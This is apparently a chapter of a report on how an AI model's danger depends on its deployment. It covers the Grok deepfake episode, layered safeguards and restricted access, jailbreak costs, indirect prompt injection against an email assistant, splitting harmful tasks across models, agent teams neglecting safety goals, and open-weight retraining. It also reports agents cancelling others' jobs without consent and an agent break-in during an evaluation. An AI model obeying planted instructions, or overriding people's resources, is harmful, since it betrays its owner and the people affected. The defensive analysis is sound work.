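The ability was not new. The British government had already proposed to outlaw models optimised for making sexual images of children, and Grok had been editing images for months. The fullest official account is the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), which followed an investigation under Canada's privacy law for companies. Its timeline separates changes to the model from changes to its deployment.

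| Date | Change | Part of the system |
|---|---|---|
| March–April 2025 | The @Grok account starts making and then editing images in public threads | Interface |
| July 2025 | A new model, Grok Imagine, keeps faces closer to the original photograph | Model |
| 23–24 December 2025 | An "Edit Image" button appears on images on X, including other people's | Interface |
| 8 January 2026 | @Grok stops answering requests for sexualised images of real people, and only paying subscribers can make images through it | Safeguards and access |
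| 14 January 2026 | The same block applies in Grok's other versions | Safeguards |

Someone who wants to alter a stranger's photograph with separate software has to save it, open the software, ask for the change and decide to publish the result. On X, the user replied in the photograph's thread with a request, and the @Grok account posted the altered image in the same thread, where the person in the photograph and everyone else could see it. Each public reply presumably also showed other users what to ask for. In Grok's own app, other people could open an image only if the user sent them a link.

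Publishing on X also gave Grok a bigger audience. X Corp. reported about 8.8 million daily users in Canada in 2025, and xAI reported about 1.3 million in early 2026. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images worldwide between 29 December and 8 January, including over 23,000 of children. The Commissioner took no position on this estimate.

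The new button does not fully explain the wave, even though the wave began within days of its release and the model had not changed since July. The button sent people to Grok's own website, but the images that caused the outcry came mainly from @Grok's replies, which had offered editing since the spring. Perhaps the button made many more people aware of image editing, and the public replies then spread the idea. The July model contributed too, because an altered picture does more damage when the face is recognisable.

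xAI had assessed the privacy risks of Grok in general but not of the @Grok account. It argued that the account needed no assessment of its own because it was only "an alternative means of access" to existing services. The Commissioner disagreed, on the grounds that an image posted to everyone in a thread affects privacy differently from one that a user makes in private. The company's assessment had considered malicious users, and it relied on limits for people who were not logged in and on the ability to ban accounts. It had not considered that a large number of users might all do the same thing, and it rated the occasional sexualised deepfake as a "low" risk.

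Both companies also argued that users were primarily responsible for what they generated. The Commissioner rejected this because the companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it commercially. Narayanan and Kapoor had conceded that a model cannot tell whether the subject of an image has consented, and the companies had no process for checking either. The Commissioner accepted that checking might be impractical on a social network, but did not excuse the companies, because they had created the difficulty themselves.

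After the January changes, the share of Grok's images showing people in minimal clothing fell from over half to nearly 10%, in samples taken by the non-profit AI Forensics. The companies' list of measures does not include a new image model, so most of the fall probably came from filters, restricted access and users' waning interest, though nobody can separate their effects. X Corp. said violations had halved. The Commissioner replied that a halving means little without the original total, and that the companies had taken over ten days to act.

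In June 2026 Commissioner Philippe Dufresne found that the companies had broken the law and asked them to suspend Grok Imagine until they could show that their safeguards worked. They refused but agreed to audits, monitoring and better risk assessments. According to FIPA's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* (2026), Dufresne said "I can't force them to do it" and added that such images were fewer but still available.

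Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom (2026), opened an investigation on 12 January into whether X protected people from illegal content, a duty that falls on the platform whatever model it uses. In a February 2026 update, Ofcom set out limits on how far the Online Safety Act covers AI chatbots. The European Commission is also investigating X under its own law on digital services, according to the law firm RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*.

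### When agents take over the human steps

The medical and laboratory studies support the view that a model's score overstates the harm it can do through its users. But the Grok case shows that this depends on the kind of harm. Making a sexualised image took one sentence from the user and no understanding, so users' limitations could hardly reduce the harm.

An agent can remove the steps from other tasks as well. If it can read the relevant files itself, the user doesn't have to describe the problem, and if it can act on its own conclusions, the user doesn't have to understand them. The first row of the medical table is roughly this case, since the model received the whole scenario and answered directly. It scored 94.9%.

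Zhang, Knight and colleagues' results suggest that in much digital biology, people already contribute less than the models they work with. On a set of molecular biology questions, the best model alone scored 49%, while novices with AI scored 25%. People who deferred to the models more tended to do better. The exception was Humanity's Last Exam, where novices with AI scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%, so a person can still improve on a model's performance. But the study used 2025 models, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that agents have since outperformed the median expert on some digital design and laboratory-automation tasks.

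Agents are worse at deciding what to do next. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave agents the records of real laboratory projects up to a decision and asked for the next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratory had decided. The score may understate their ability a little, because a laboratory's choice is not always the only sensible one. But a one-sentence hint was enough to show that the agents had the necessary knowledge. A trained biologist could supply that hint and a novice probably couldn't, which is another reason to expect the same model to be more dangerous with a more skilled user.

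How much of a model's ability is lost when a person uses it therefore depends partly on the model. A model that copes with vague questions, asks for the missing symptom or carries out the plan itself leaves less for the user to get wrong. For an attack carried out entirely on computers, the loss could fall to almost nothing. In biology, somebody still has to do the physical work or have access to machines that can. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, or of what novices could do with tools that automate laboratory work.

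## Safeguards and access: one model offered at several levels of danger

When an agent can carry out every step of a computer attack, a user's lack of skill no longer protects anyone, so protection depends on the safeguards the developer puts between the model and the user. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both sold models with strong hacking abilities, with more safeguards for some customers than for others, and their figures show how much a model's danger depends on those safeguards.

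### The layers between a model and a user

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the model the company released in September, describes a fairly typical set of layered safeguards.

| Layer | What it does | Where it is |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The model declines certain requests | In the weights |
| Classifiers | Smaller AI models check requests and answers, and block some of them | Software that the company runs |
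| Account monitoring | The company looks for suspicious patterns over time and can restrict or ban a user | The company's records and staff |
| Vetted access | Approved users face fewer restrictions | The company's decision |
| Suspension | Someone cuts off access to the model | The company, sometimes under government orders |

The classifiers work in stages. A fast one checks whether a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or hacking. If it does, a slower model checks the answer against OpenAI's rules and blocks it if necessary. In higher-risk cases, another classifier reads the model's activations, the numbers the network computes while answering. When these resemble the start of something harmful, the system pauses the output until a separate check is complete.

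Account monitoring catches patterns that aren't visible in a single request, such as repeated attempts to link several software flaws into one attack. OpenAI may respond by blocking more of the user's requests, suggesting they apply for vetted access, or banning them.

Only the refusals are part of the model, so anyone who copied the weights would not get the other layers. OpenAI also trained Astra to follow a second, stricter set of limits, which the company switches on for accounts it considers risky. The stricter behaviour is in the weights, but the decision to use it depends on account records that the model does not have.

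### Three ways to get a hacking model

Daybreak is OpenAI's programme for giving security professionals fuller access to such models. Applicants must verify their identity, accept monitoring and attest that their work is authorised. The table compares the programme's two tiers, Blue and Red, with default access, using response rates from Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (August 2026).

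| Access | Model | Difference from default access | Advanced hacking requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 1.5% |
| Daybreak Blue | GPT-5.6 Sol | No outside filters on hacking requests | 2% |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6-Cyber | A differently trained model | 95% |

The rates come from an internal OpenAI test. The requests involve tasks like bypassing a login or gaining extra privileges on a computer, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Blue users get the same weights as everyone else. OpenAI made the Red model by training Sol further, partly to improve its hacking and partly to reduce its refusals.

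Across these three rates, removing the outside filters added only half a percentage point, while the extra training added 93 points. The filters matter a great deal for more routine security work, however, as the Astra system card shows.

| Request | Sol, default | Sol, Blue | Astra, default | Astra, Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write code proving that a flaw can be attacked | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
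| Carry out a test attack | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

The filters blocked routine requests that the models would usually have helped with. The models themselves refuse the advanced requests, leaving the filters little to block. Even through Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the advanced requests. A thief with a copy of Astra's weights would therefore probably get help with most of the routine work immediately, but would have to retrain the model or find a jailbreak to get help with the rest.

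The extra training seems to have changed what Sol will do much more than what it can do. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol on one test of turning known flaws into attacks. Sol did better on a harder test, under that test's standard limit of 300 turns per attempt, and was better at finding flaws and writing reports about them. OpenAI rated both models "High" for hacking, one level below the top, although GPT-5.6-Cyber answered almost 50 times as many advanced requests as Sol.

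### How often Astra refuses

Astra is the first model OpenAI has placed at its top level, "Critical", which roughly means that the model can break into many well-protected systems unaided if it has the right tools. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen the safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra refused 91.5% of a set of hacking-related jailbreak attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

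OpenAI ran this test on the models without their production filters, so it measures only the refusals trained into the weights. The prompts came from AI attackers told to jailbreak earlier GPT models, which favours Astra in the comparison. OpenAI says the earlier models' lower scores were to be expected and do not represent ordinary use. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training Astra, which makes it less likely that Astra had only learned to recognise one attacker's style.

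At a 91.5% refusal rate, about one attempt in 12 gets through, so an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have a 59% chance of at least one success. These prompts were unusually hard to resist, but the calculation shows why the other layers are necessary. An attacker using the product also has to get past the filters, and each failed attempt gives the account monitors more to notice.

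The full set of layers did better than refusals alone. Four private companies tried to jailbreak the protected system and found nothing that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. But OpenAI's own search, with access to the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard rules, found new jailbreaks that produced help with developing attacks. The company then added countermeasures.

### The model the US government switched off

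Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They "share the same underlying model", according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Some of Fable 5's safeguards involve training, so the two models' weights may differ, but Anthropic says the safeguards are what make Fable 5 less useful to attackers.

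Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported. The order included Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut them off for everyone.

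The immediate cause was a failure of safeguards. Amazon had shown officials how to use a jailbreak to reach some of Mythos's abilities, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Concern about unauthorised Chinese access reportedly also played a part (Nolan, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, Fortune, 2026).

On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed a list of named organisations to use Mythos 5, while Fable 5 remained unavailable (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). On 30 June the department withdrew all the controls. The less protected version returned first because the government trusted its intended users.

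In the meantime, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but wrongly flags ordinary programming work more often. The company's account of what changed does not mention any change to the underlying model. Anthropic also promised to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that Reuters saw. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, the Reuters report carried by techpartner.news, adds that the Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls.

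Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Lutnick, when he lifted the restrictions, referred to "the diversion risks now presented by" the two models. He attributed the risks to the models, yet by his own account the risks had changed in 18 days, and the changes Anthropic reported were all in the deployment context.

The order also targeted the models. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department had apparently never before treated a model, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. The department also counted remote use as an export, although its own published opinions had long held that using software over the internet did not count as one. Without that second step, the order would have had little effect, because Anthropic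 was selling access to the models and keeping the weights.

### Where the layers give way

Anthropic suspects that no company can currently make a model that resists every jailbreak, but it disputes that this one was serious. In its tests, several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found for Amazon, and every model it tried could reproduce the one attack demonstration in the report. Anthropic is an interested party, but its tests address the right question, which is how much risk this jailbreak added.

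Some companies' safeguards are much harder to get past than others'. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the nonprofit research organisation FAR.AI compared four models in July 2026 by estimating what an attacker would have to spend to find a "universal" jailbreak, one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as hacking. For xAI's Grok 4.5, the estimate was $58 to cover all fields and $24 for hacking alone. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

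These prices help determine the capability envelope, the best result that a given actor can get from a model. For someone with $100, Grok's safeguards barely shrink the envelope, while Sol's shrink it considerably. But the prices do not measure how much an attacker gains, and a cheap jailbreak of a weaker model may be worth less than an expensive jailbreak of a stronger one. They are also based on an attacker who makes little effort. With some models, expert attackers found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

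Stronger safeguards also block more harmless requests from honest users. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested the protected version of Astra on biology requests. It refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the share of harmless requests it allowed fell from 99% to 95.3%. A company under commercial pressure has a reason to loosen the safeguards again.

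If someone steals the weights, every safeguard except the model's refusals disappears, and the company can no longer withdraw the model. OpenAI encrypts Astra's saved copies, limits who can reach them and watches for attempts to send them out of its network. Vetted access creates a similar but smaller problem, because an attacker who takes over an approved account gets that account's permissions. OpenAI has therefore required individual Daybreak users to have hardware security keys since September.

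Safeguards also work only where a company applies them. OpenAI believes its production safeguards would have prevented its agents from breaking into Hugging Face, but the break-in happened during an internal evaluation, not in a product. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to its own use of Astra. Even in products, its monitor for agents that exceed their instructions cannot pause some requests from other programs, because nothing links those requests into one conversation.

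Governments can add another layer of safeguards, but they have weaknesses of their own. In July a senior Commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the June order and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (Chatham House, 2026) calls the administration's approach "volatile". A model that is safe because of a government order may stop being safe when officials change their minds, even if the model itself stays the same.

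### Harmless here, or dangerous and contained

There are therefore two ways to describe a model like Fable 5. In the first, the model is close to harmless in its public configuration, and Mythos 5 is a different, more dangerous system that contains the same model. In the second, there is one dangerous model, which Anthropic restricts for the public and lifts restrictions on for partners.

Anthropic's language leans towards the first description. The company writes that Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model, while Fable 5 provides "no such unique offensive capabilities" because of its safeguards. Here "capabilities" means what a customer can get out of the system, and in that sense the claim may well be true. A customer's employer or insurer would also want to know what the customer can get out of it, since neither will ever deal with the model in any other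 form.

The government's behaviour fits the second description better. It left Anthropic's other models alone, though some of them could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. Its concern makes more sense if it feared what a better jailbreak might release from Fable 5. Some of the evidence OpenAI reported for Astra's "Critical" rating likewise came from tests with Blue access, which is less restricted than what most customers get. Encrypting the saved copies is also a precaution against what the model could do elsewhere.

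A model is better described as "dangerous and contained" than as "harmless" if the danger would return as soon as someone stopped maintaining a safeguard. Filters fit that description because they have to keep running, unlike a scaffold, which someone has to build before a model can use it. Switching off the filter took Astra from 2.4% to 92% on the requests for proof that a flaw can be attacked. Trained refusals fall in between, because removing them takes some work, though not much for anyone who has the weights. "Harmless" would be a fair word if recovering the ability took months of specialist effort. Fable 5 is far from that point, since Anthropic already runs the same underlying model with fewer safeguards for other customers.

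## Dangers that appear only when safe parts are combined

A company that tests a model together with its safeguards, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, learns how that configuration behaves. Its customers then connect the model to their email, to other companies' models or to other copies of itself, and usually nobody has tested those combinations. Parts that each pass a safety test can form a system that fails the same test, so a model's safety certificate does not show that a system containing it is safe.

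Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves this with the smallest possible case. One agent has ability *u*, another has ability *v*, and a forbidden outcome *f* requires both:

*u* and *v* together → *f*

For example, one agent can read a company's payroll and another can post on its website. Neither can publish everyone's salary, so both pass a test for that outcome, but an agent with both abilities would fail. Spera grants that the mathematics is simple and that security specialists have studied the same effect for decades. Steps that need several abilities at once occurred in 42.6% of the recorded tasks that Spera took from public collections of agents using several tools. Those were ordinary tasks, so the figure doesn't show how often combinations are dangerous.

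*Runaway Reaction* (2026) studies "skills", add-ons that people install in an agent, and argues that every skill in a safe combination is itself safe, but safe skills can form an unsafe combination. The first claim holds only if adding a part never removes an ability. A filter does remove abilities, so a dangerous model behind a good filter can be a safe system. Test results may therefore fail to carry over from the parts to the whole or from the whole to the parts, as Leveson's argument about components implies.

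Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. An agent with 20 tools has 190 possible pairs of tools and 1,140 possible triples.

### An email assistant with three permissions

The best-known dangerous combination involves permissions. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns that an attacker can easily make an agent act against its owner if the agent can read private data, takes in text written by strangers, and can send information out. The attacker can plant instructions in a web page or an email, a technique called indirect prompt injection. This works because a language model receives its owner's instructions and the text it is working on as a single sequence of tokens, and cannot reliably distinguish the instructions that have authority from those that don't.

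Suppose an assistant summarises its owner's inbox and answers routine messages. An attacker emails the owner a note asking the assistant to forward any password-reset messages to an outside address and then delete them. The assistant reads the note while preparing a summary, mistakes it for a request from its owner and complies. The attacker never broke into anything, and the owner had good reasons to grant each permission.

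Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the warning into a design rule. Until someone can reliably detect planted instructions, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of the three properties in one session. Meta's example is an email assistant, which a developer can protect in three ways.

| Permission to restrict | How | Why the theft fails | What the owner loses |
|---|---|---|---|
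| Reading strangers' text | Process only email from trusted senders | The planted note never reaches the model | Summaries of everyone else's email |
| Reading private data | Run the assistant in a test environment | It has nothing worth stealing | Nearly all its usefulness |
| Sending | Let a person approve each draft, or send only to trusted recipients | The stolen messages stay in the inbox | A little time for each reply |

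The developer should restrict sending, because the assistant has to read a private inbox full of messages from other people to do its job. The developer also has to block less obvious ways for data to leave. Willison points out that loading an image or showing the owner a link can also send data out.

Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it covers changing things as well as communicating. An assistant that needs approval to send messages but not to delete them could still delete the password-reset messages. The rule also does not make the remaining two permissions harmless. Meta warns that people approve requests without reading them, and that the rule does not address an agent's own mistakes.

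The main advantage of removing a permission is that nobody has to predict what the model will do. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves that no algorithm can make that prediction for every agent able to run programs. The proof uses an agent that runs some program and, if that program ever finishes, runs a dangerous one. Predicting whether this agent is dangerous requires knowing whether the first program finishes, which no algorithm can determine for all programs. If memory and running time are limited, the prediction is possible in principle, but computing it may take far too long.

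The paper's title overstates what its proof shows. The proof rules out a checking method that works for every agent, but a developer needs to check only one agent and can build it to be easy to check. For example, an assistant that cannot send anything cannot leak the user's inbox, whatever text the model produces.

### One harmful task, two models

A person can also combine models from different companies. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, paired a strong model that refuses harmful requests with a weak one that accepts them but lacks skill. Many harmful tasks contain a difficult but harmless part and an easy but harmful part. The strong model did the difficult part and the weak model did the harmful part, so nobody had to get around the strong model's safety training.

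In one experiment, the goal was to produce a working program with a deliberate security flaw. The "alone" column gives the better of two attempts by a single model, which received the whole task at once in one attempt and in two parts in the other.

| Weak model | Alone | Combined with Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 3% | 43% |
| Mistral 7B | 24% | 50% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25% | 31% |

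Claude 3 Opus never succeeded alone. The second row is the most striking. Dividing the task within one model achieved almost nothing there, so the gain came from combining the two models. The last two rows are weaker evidence, because a model that succeeds a quarter of the time alone is not a safe part. Another language model, GPT-4, judged all the results.

Jones and colleagues expect the danger to grow as both kinds of model improve. In this experiment, the weak model mattered much more. Replacing the strong model, Claude 3 Opus, with Haiku, the smallest model in the same family, lowered the success rate only from 43% to 39%, while replacing the weak model, Llama 2 70B, with a smaller Llama 2 model lowered it to 4%. A strong model can therefore become more dangerous when another company releases a better weak one, even if the strong model's weights, safeguards and test results are unchanged.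 For this reason, Jones and colleagues want developers to keep testing combinations for as long as a model is in use.

Better alignment of the strong model would not have helped, because it received only a legitimate programming exercise. This is a harder version of the missing-context problem that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, since the harmful step happens in a different model.

Later work has looked for defences. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) found divided tasks much harder to detect than jailbreaks, especially when the attacker hides the relevant requests among unrelated ones. Judging all of a user's requests together worked consistently better than judging them one by one, which supports the account monitoring that companies now do. But a company can monitor only its own service. If the weak model runs on the attacker's computer, the company's records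 contain only the requests that are harmless on their own.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) extends the problem to agents, using 253 harmful tasks, each divided into about six steps designed to look harmless on their own. Company policy was slower to adapt. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (January 2026) observed that the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind focused on attacks against a company's own models and did not mention harmful combinations of models.

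### Copies of one model working as a team

Problems can appear even when the combined parts are identical. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared teams of agents with single agents on 12 consulting and software tasks in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. They found that the teams met business goals better but followed ethical guidelines less well. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) then investigated why in *Aligning AI Teams*.

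In the main experiment, agents built a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost under $1,000. They could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating only the 27 needed to reach 95% brings the average to $1,445. The experiment therefore measured which goal the agents sacrificed.

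In one condition, a single agent built the whole program, and in the other, a manager divided the work among eight programmers, all running on the same model. A second task was a news recommender, where getting more views conflicted with limiting misinformation. The table shows the difference between the team's average safety score and the single agent's, in percentage points.

| Model | Sepsis program | News recommender |
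|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | −59 | −3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −36 | −17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −35 | −12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | −14 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | −5 | −15 |

The most capable model, Mythos Preview, had the smallest gap on the recommender task and the largest on the other. A developer who measured only the recommender would have concluded that Mythos Preview works safely in teams.

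Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer kept to its own module, and teams less often ran the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients, or tried to fix it. Differences in these behaviours accounted for 84% of the sepsis gap but only 16% of the recommender gap. The researchers caution that these percentages do not establish cause, because they observed the behaviours and did not assign them.

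Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements first and to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change anyone's code. With Mythos Preview, appointing the safety lead alone raised the sepsis score by 79 points, more than the team had lost. This gain came from changing the division of responsibility while keeping the same weights. All the models came from Anthropic, so other companies' models may respond differently.

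Agents that serve different people have a further difficulty because they share no goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested five models in 77 scenarios where people's requests competed for a limited resource. It compared one agent serving everybody with a team of agents that each served one person and could message each other. With Claude Opus 5, the single agent achieved 64% of the best possible result when researchers shared a computing budget, and the team achieved 30%. When programmers shared a queue for releasing software, the figures were 92% and 81%. At a fully booked clinic, the single agent got 84% of urgent patients an appointment in time and rebooked the patients they displaced, compared with 71% for the team. In group orders and bookings, the single agent honoured one person's special request about twice as often as the team did.

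The causes varied. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In the group orders, the agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the special request, but it often ordered before the message appeared in its prompt.

The remedies that worked also varied by task. On the shared budget, small teams did better than the single agent when a team leader was told to rank jobs by value. For group orders, letting only a leader check out didn't help, but blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages did. When Paliskara and colleagues reran orders that had failed, Opus 5 teams honoured the request 73% of the time with the block and 46% without it. At the clinic, firmer instructions about booking raised the Opus 5 team from 71% to 95%, well above the single agent, but letting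 the agents message each other made that team worse.

Most of these losses were merely wasteful, though a missed urgent appointment is harmful. They also occurred in settings where somebody could rewrite the instructions or appoint a leader. When agents belonging to strangers interact online, there may be nobody who can do either.

### How much a better part helps

The quality of the parts still matters. For the email assistant, the chance that one attempted theft succeeds is roughly

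*a* × *b* × *c* × *p*

where *a*, *b* and *c* are 1 if the assistant has the corresponding permission and 0 if it does not, and *p* is the chance that the model obeys the planted instruction. Removing any permission makes the result zero for every model. If the owner needs all three, the danger depends on *p*, and models differ widely in it.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 injection attempts against 13 models. Every model failed at least sometimes, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more robust. The contestants knew more about the agent's situation than most real attackers would, so the ratio between models' success rates is probably more informative than the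 rates themselves.

*INFUSE* (2026), a more recent test, likewise found rates from 8.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 41.9% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored lower, at 3.2%, because a spending limit cut its runs short.

Newer models resist prompt injection even better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8. An owner who can't give up any of the three permissions can remove much of the danger by choosing such a model, but not all of it, since an attacker who can write to a million inboxes profits even from a very low success rate.

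The rate also depends on where the model is used. According to Anthropic figures reported by VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted programming environment. In a graphical interface, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the figure was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. A buyer using *p* to choose a model therefore needs a measurement from a setting like their own.

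Models also differ in how they work with others. In Paliskara and colleagues' shared-budget scenarios, agents running on OpenAI's and Alibaba's models cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 never did. But runs with such interference usually completed more valuable work, so the better model for a shared system depends on whether the buyer cares more about the total value or about the people whose jobs were cancelled or shrunk.

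## Open-weight release: what is left of context when anyone can run the model

Whoever runs a system can change it when it proves dangerous, for instance by taking away an agent's permission to send email. A developer that publishes a model's weights hands that power to everyone who downloads them. Developers have good reasons to publish. A hospital can run the model on its own machines without sending patient data to anyone, researchers can study how the network works, and no company can retire the model while people still depend on it. But the developer gives up almost every safeguard it operates itself.

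### What the developer gives up

| Control | While the developer runs the model | After it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filters | Check every request and answer | Anyone running a copy can leave them out |
| Monitoring | Uses the history of each account | The developer has no records |
| Bans | Cut off a user | There are no accounts to close |
| Updates | One fix reaches everybody | A fix reaches only those who install it |
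| Labels on AI-made content | The service adds them | Users can strip them or never add them |
| Withdrawal | The developer switches the model off | Existing copies keep working |

A developer permanently loses these options when it releases a model's weights, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

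A licence can still formally restrict how people use a model after its weights are released. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released its 2.8-trillion-parameter model Kimi K3 under a restrictive licence. Such terms can deter companies that have something to lose in court, but criminals can ignore them.

Anyone who downloads a model's weights also gets its trained refusals, but further training on a small number of harmful examples can undo them, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai. Companies can even weaken refusals by accident when they train a model further on their own harmless data.

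### Assessing every context at once

The developer of a hosted model can test the few configurations it sells. Nobody can list the configurations that strangers will build around a downloadable model, so an assessor has to look for the worst of them. The relevant measure is then the capability envelope, the best result that a given actor could get. It is wider for a downloadable model, because the actor can retrain the model as well as choose the scaffold and the budget:

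E(M, A) = the maximum of score(M′, s, b)

As before, *s* and *b* are the scaffold and the budget, and M′ is any model that A could make from M. The retraining has to cost much less than building a comparable model from scratch. Otherwise A did not need M, and the result is not evidence about M.

Tse and colleagues likewise recommend assessing the "upper envelope" of what the weights make possible. They distinguish four kinds of actor: ordinary users with ready-made tools, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and organisations with resources like the model developer's. A professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. In the formula, the M′ available to a novice therefore includes every altered version that anyone has shared.

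### Testing for the worst case

Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tried to estimate how dangerous modified versions could become by training the larger model to be as dangerous as possible (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often the released version refused harmful requests, which is little help once people can retrain it.

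The imagined attacker had technical expertise and could spend a million dollars or more on computing, but could not build a similar model from scratch. The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests until it refused almost none of them, and it still had its general abilities. They then trained it further in biology, using specialist material and a web browser. For hacking, they trained it on 264 competition exercises and blocked the websites that carried solutions.

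The biology training raised many of gpt-oss's scores, partly because the model had stopped refusing. The retrained model still scored below OpenAI's o3 on every internal biology test except one, where it was a point ahead. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which a model would give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The retrained gpt-oss was generally the strongest of the open models compared, but on most tests some existing open model came close to the version OpenAI planned to release.

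The hacking training achieved very little. The model had never refused the hacking tests, and it mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. Needing that many attempts would probably deter anyone attacking a live network.

These results helped persuade OpenAI to release the model. They are a lower bound, because the researchers used simple scaffolds and small training sets and did not put back the biology text that OpenAI had left out of the original training. But the researchers did not retrain the rival open models either, so they probably overstated gpt-oss's lead.

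OpenAI offered o3 only through its own services, and Wallace and colleagues used a version without refusals in the biology tests to represent what an attacker might get by jailbreaking it. The comparison with o3 therefore assumes that attackers can get past its safeguards. An assessor with more faith in those safeguards would conclude that publishing an equally able model adds more danger than the comparison suggests.

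Wallace and colleagues also warn against relying only on comparisons with existing open models. If each new open model scores 3 points higher on a test of dangerous capabilities than the best one before it, no single release looks alarming, but after ten releases the best score has risen 30 points. They therefore want developers to consider the absolute level of risk too.

### Safety that survives a download

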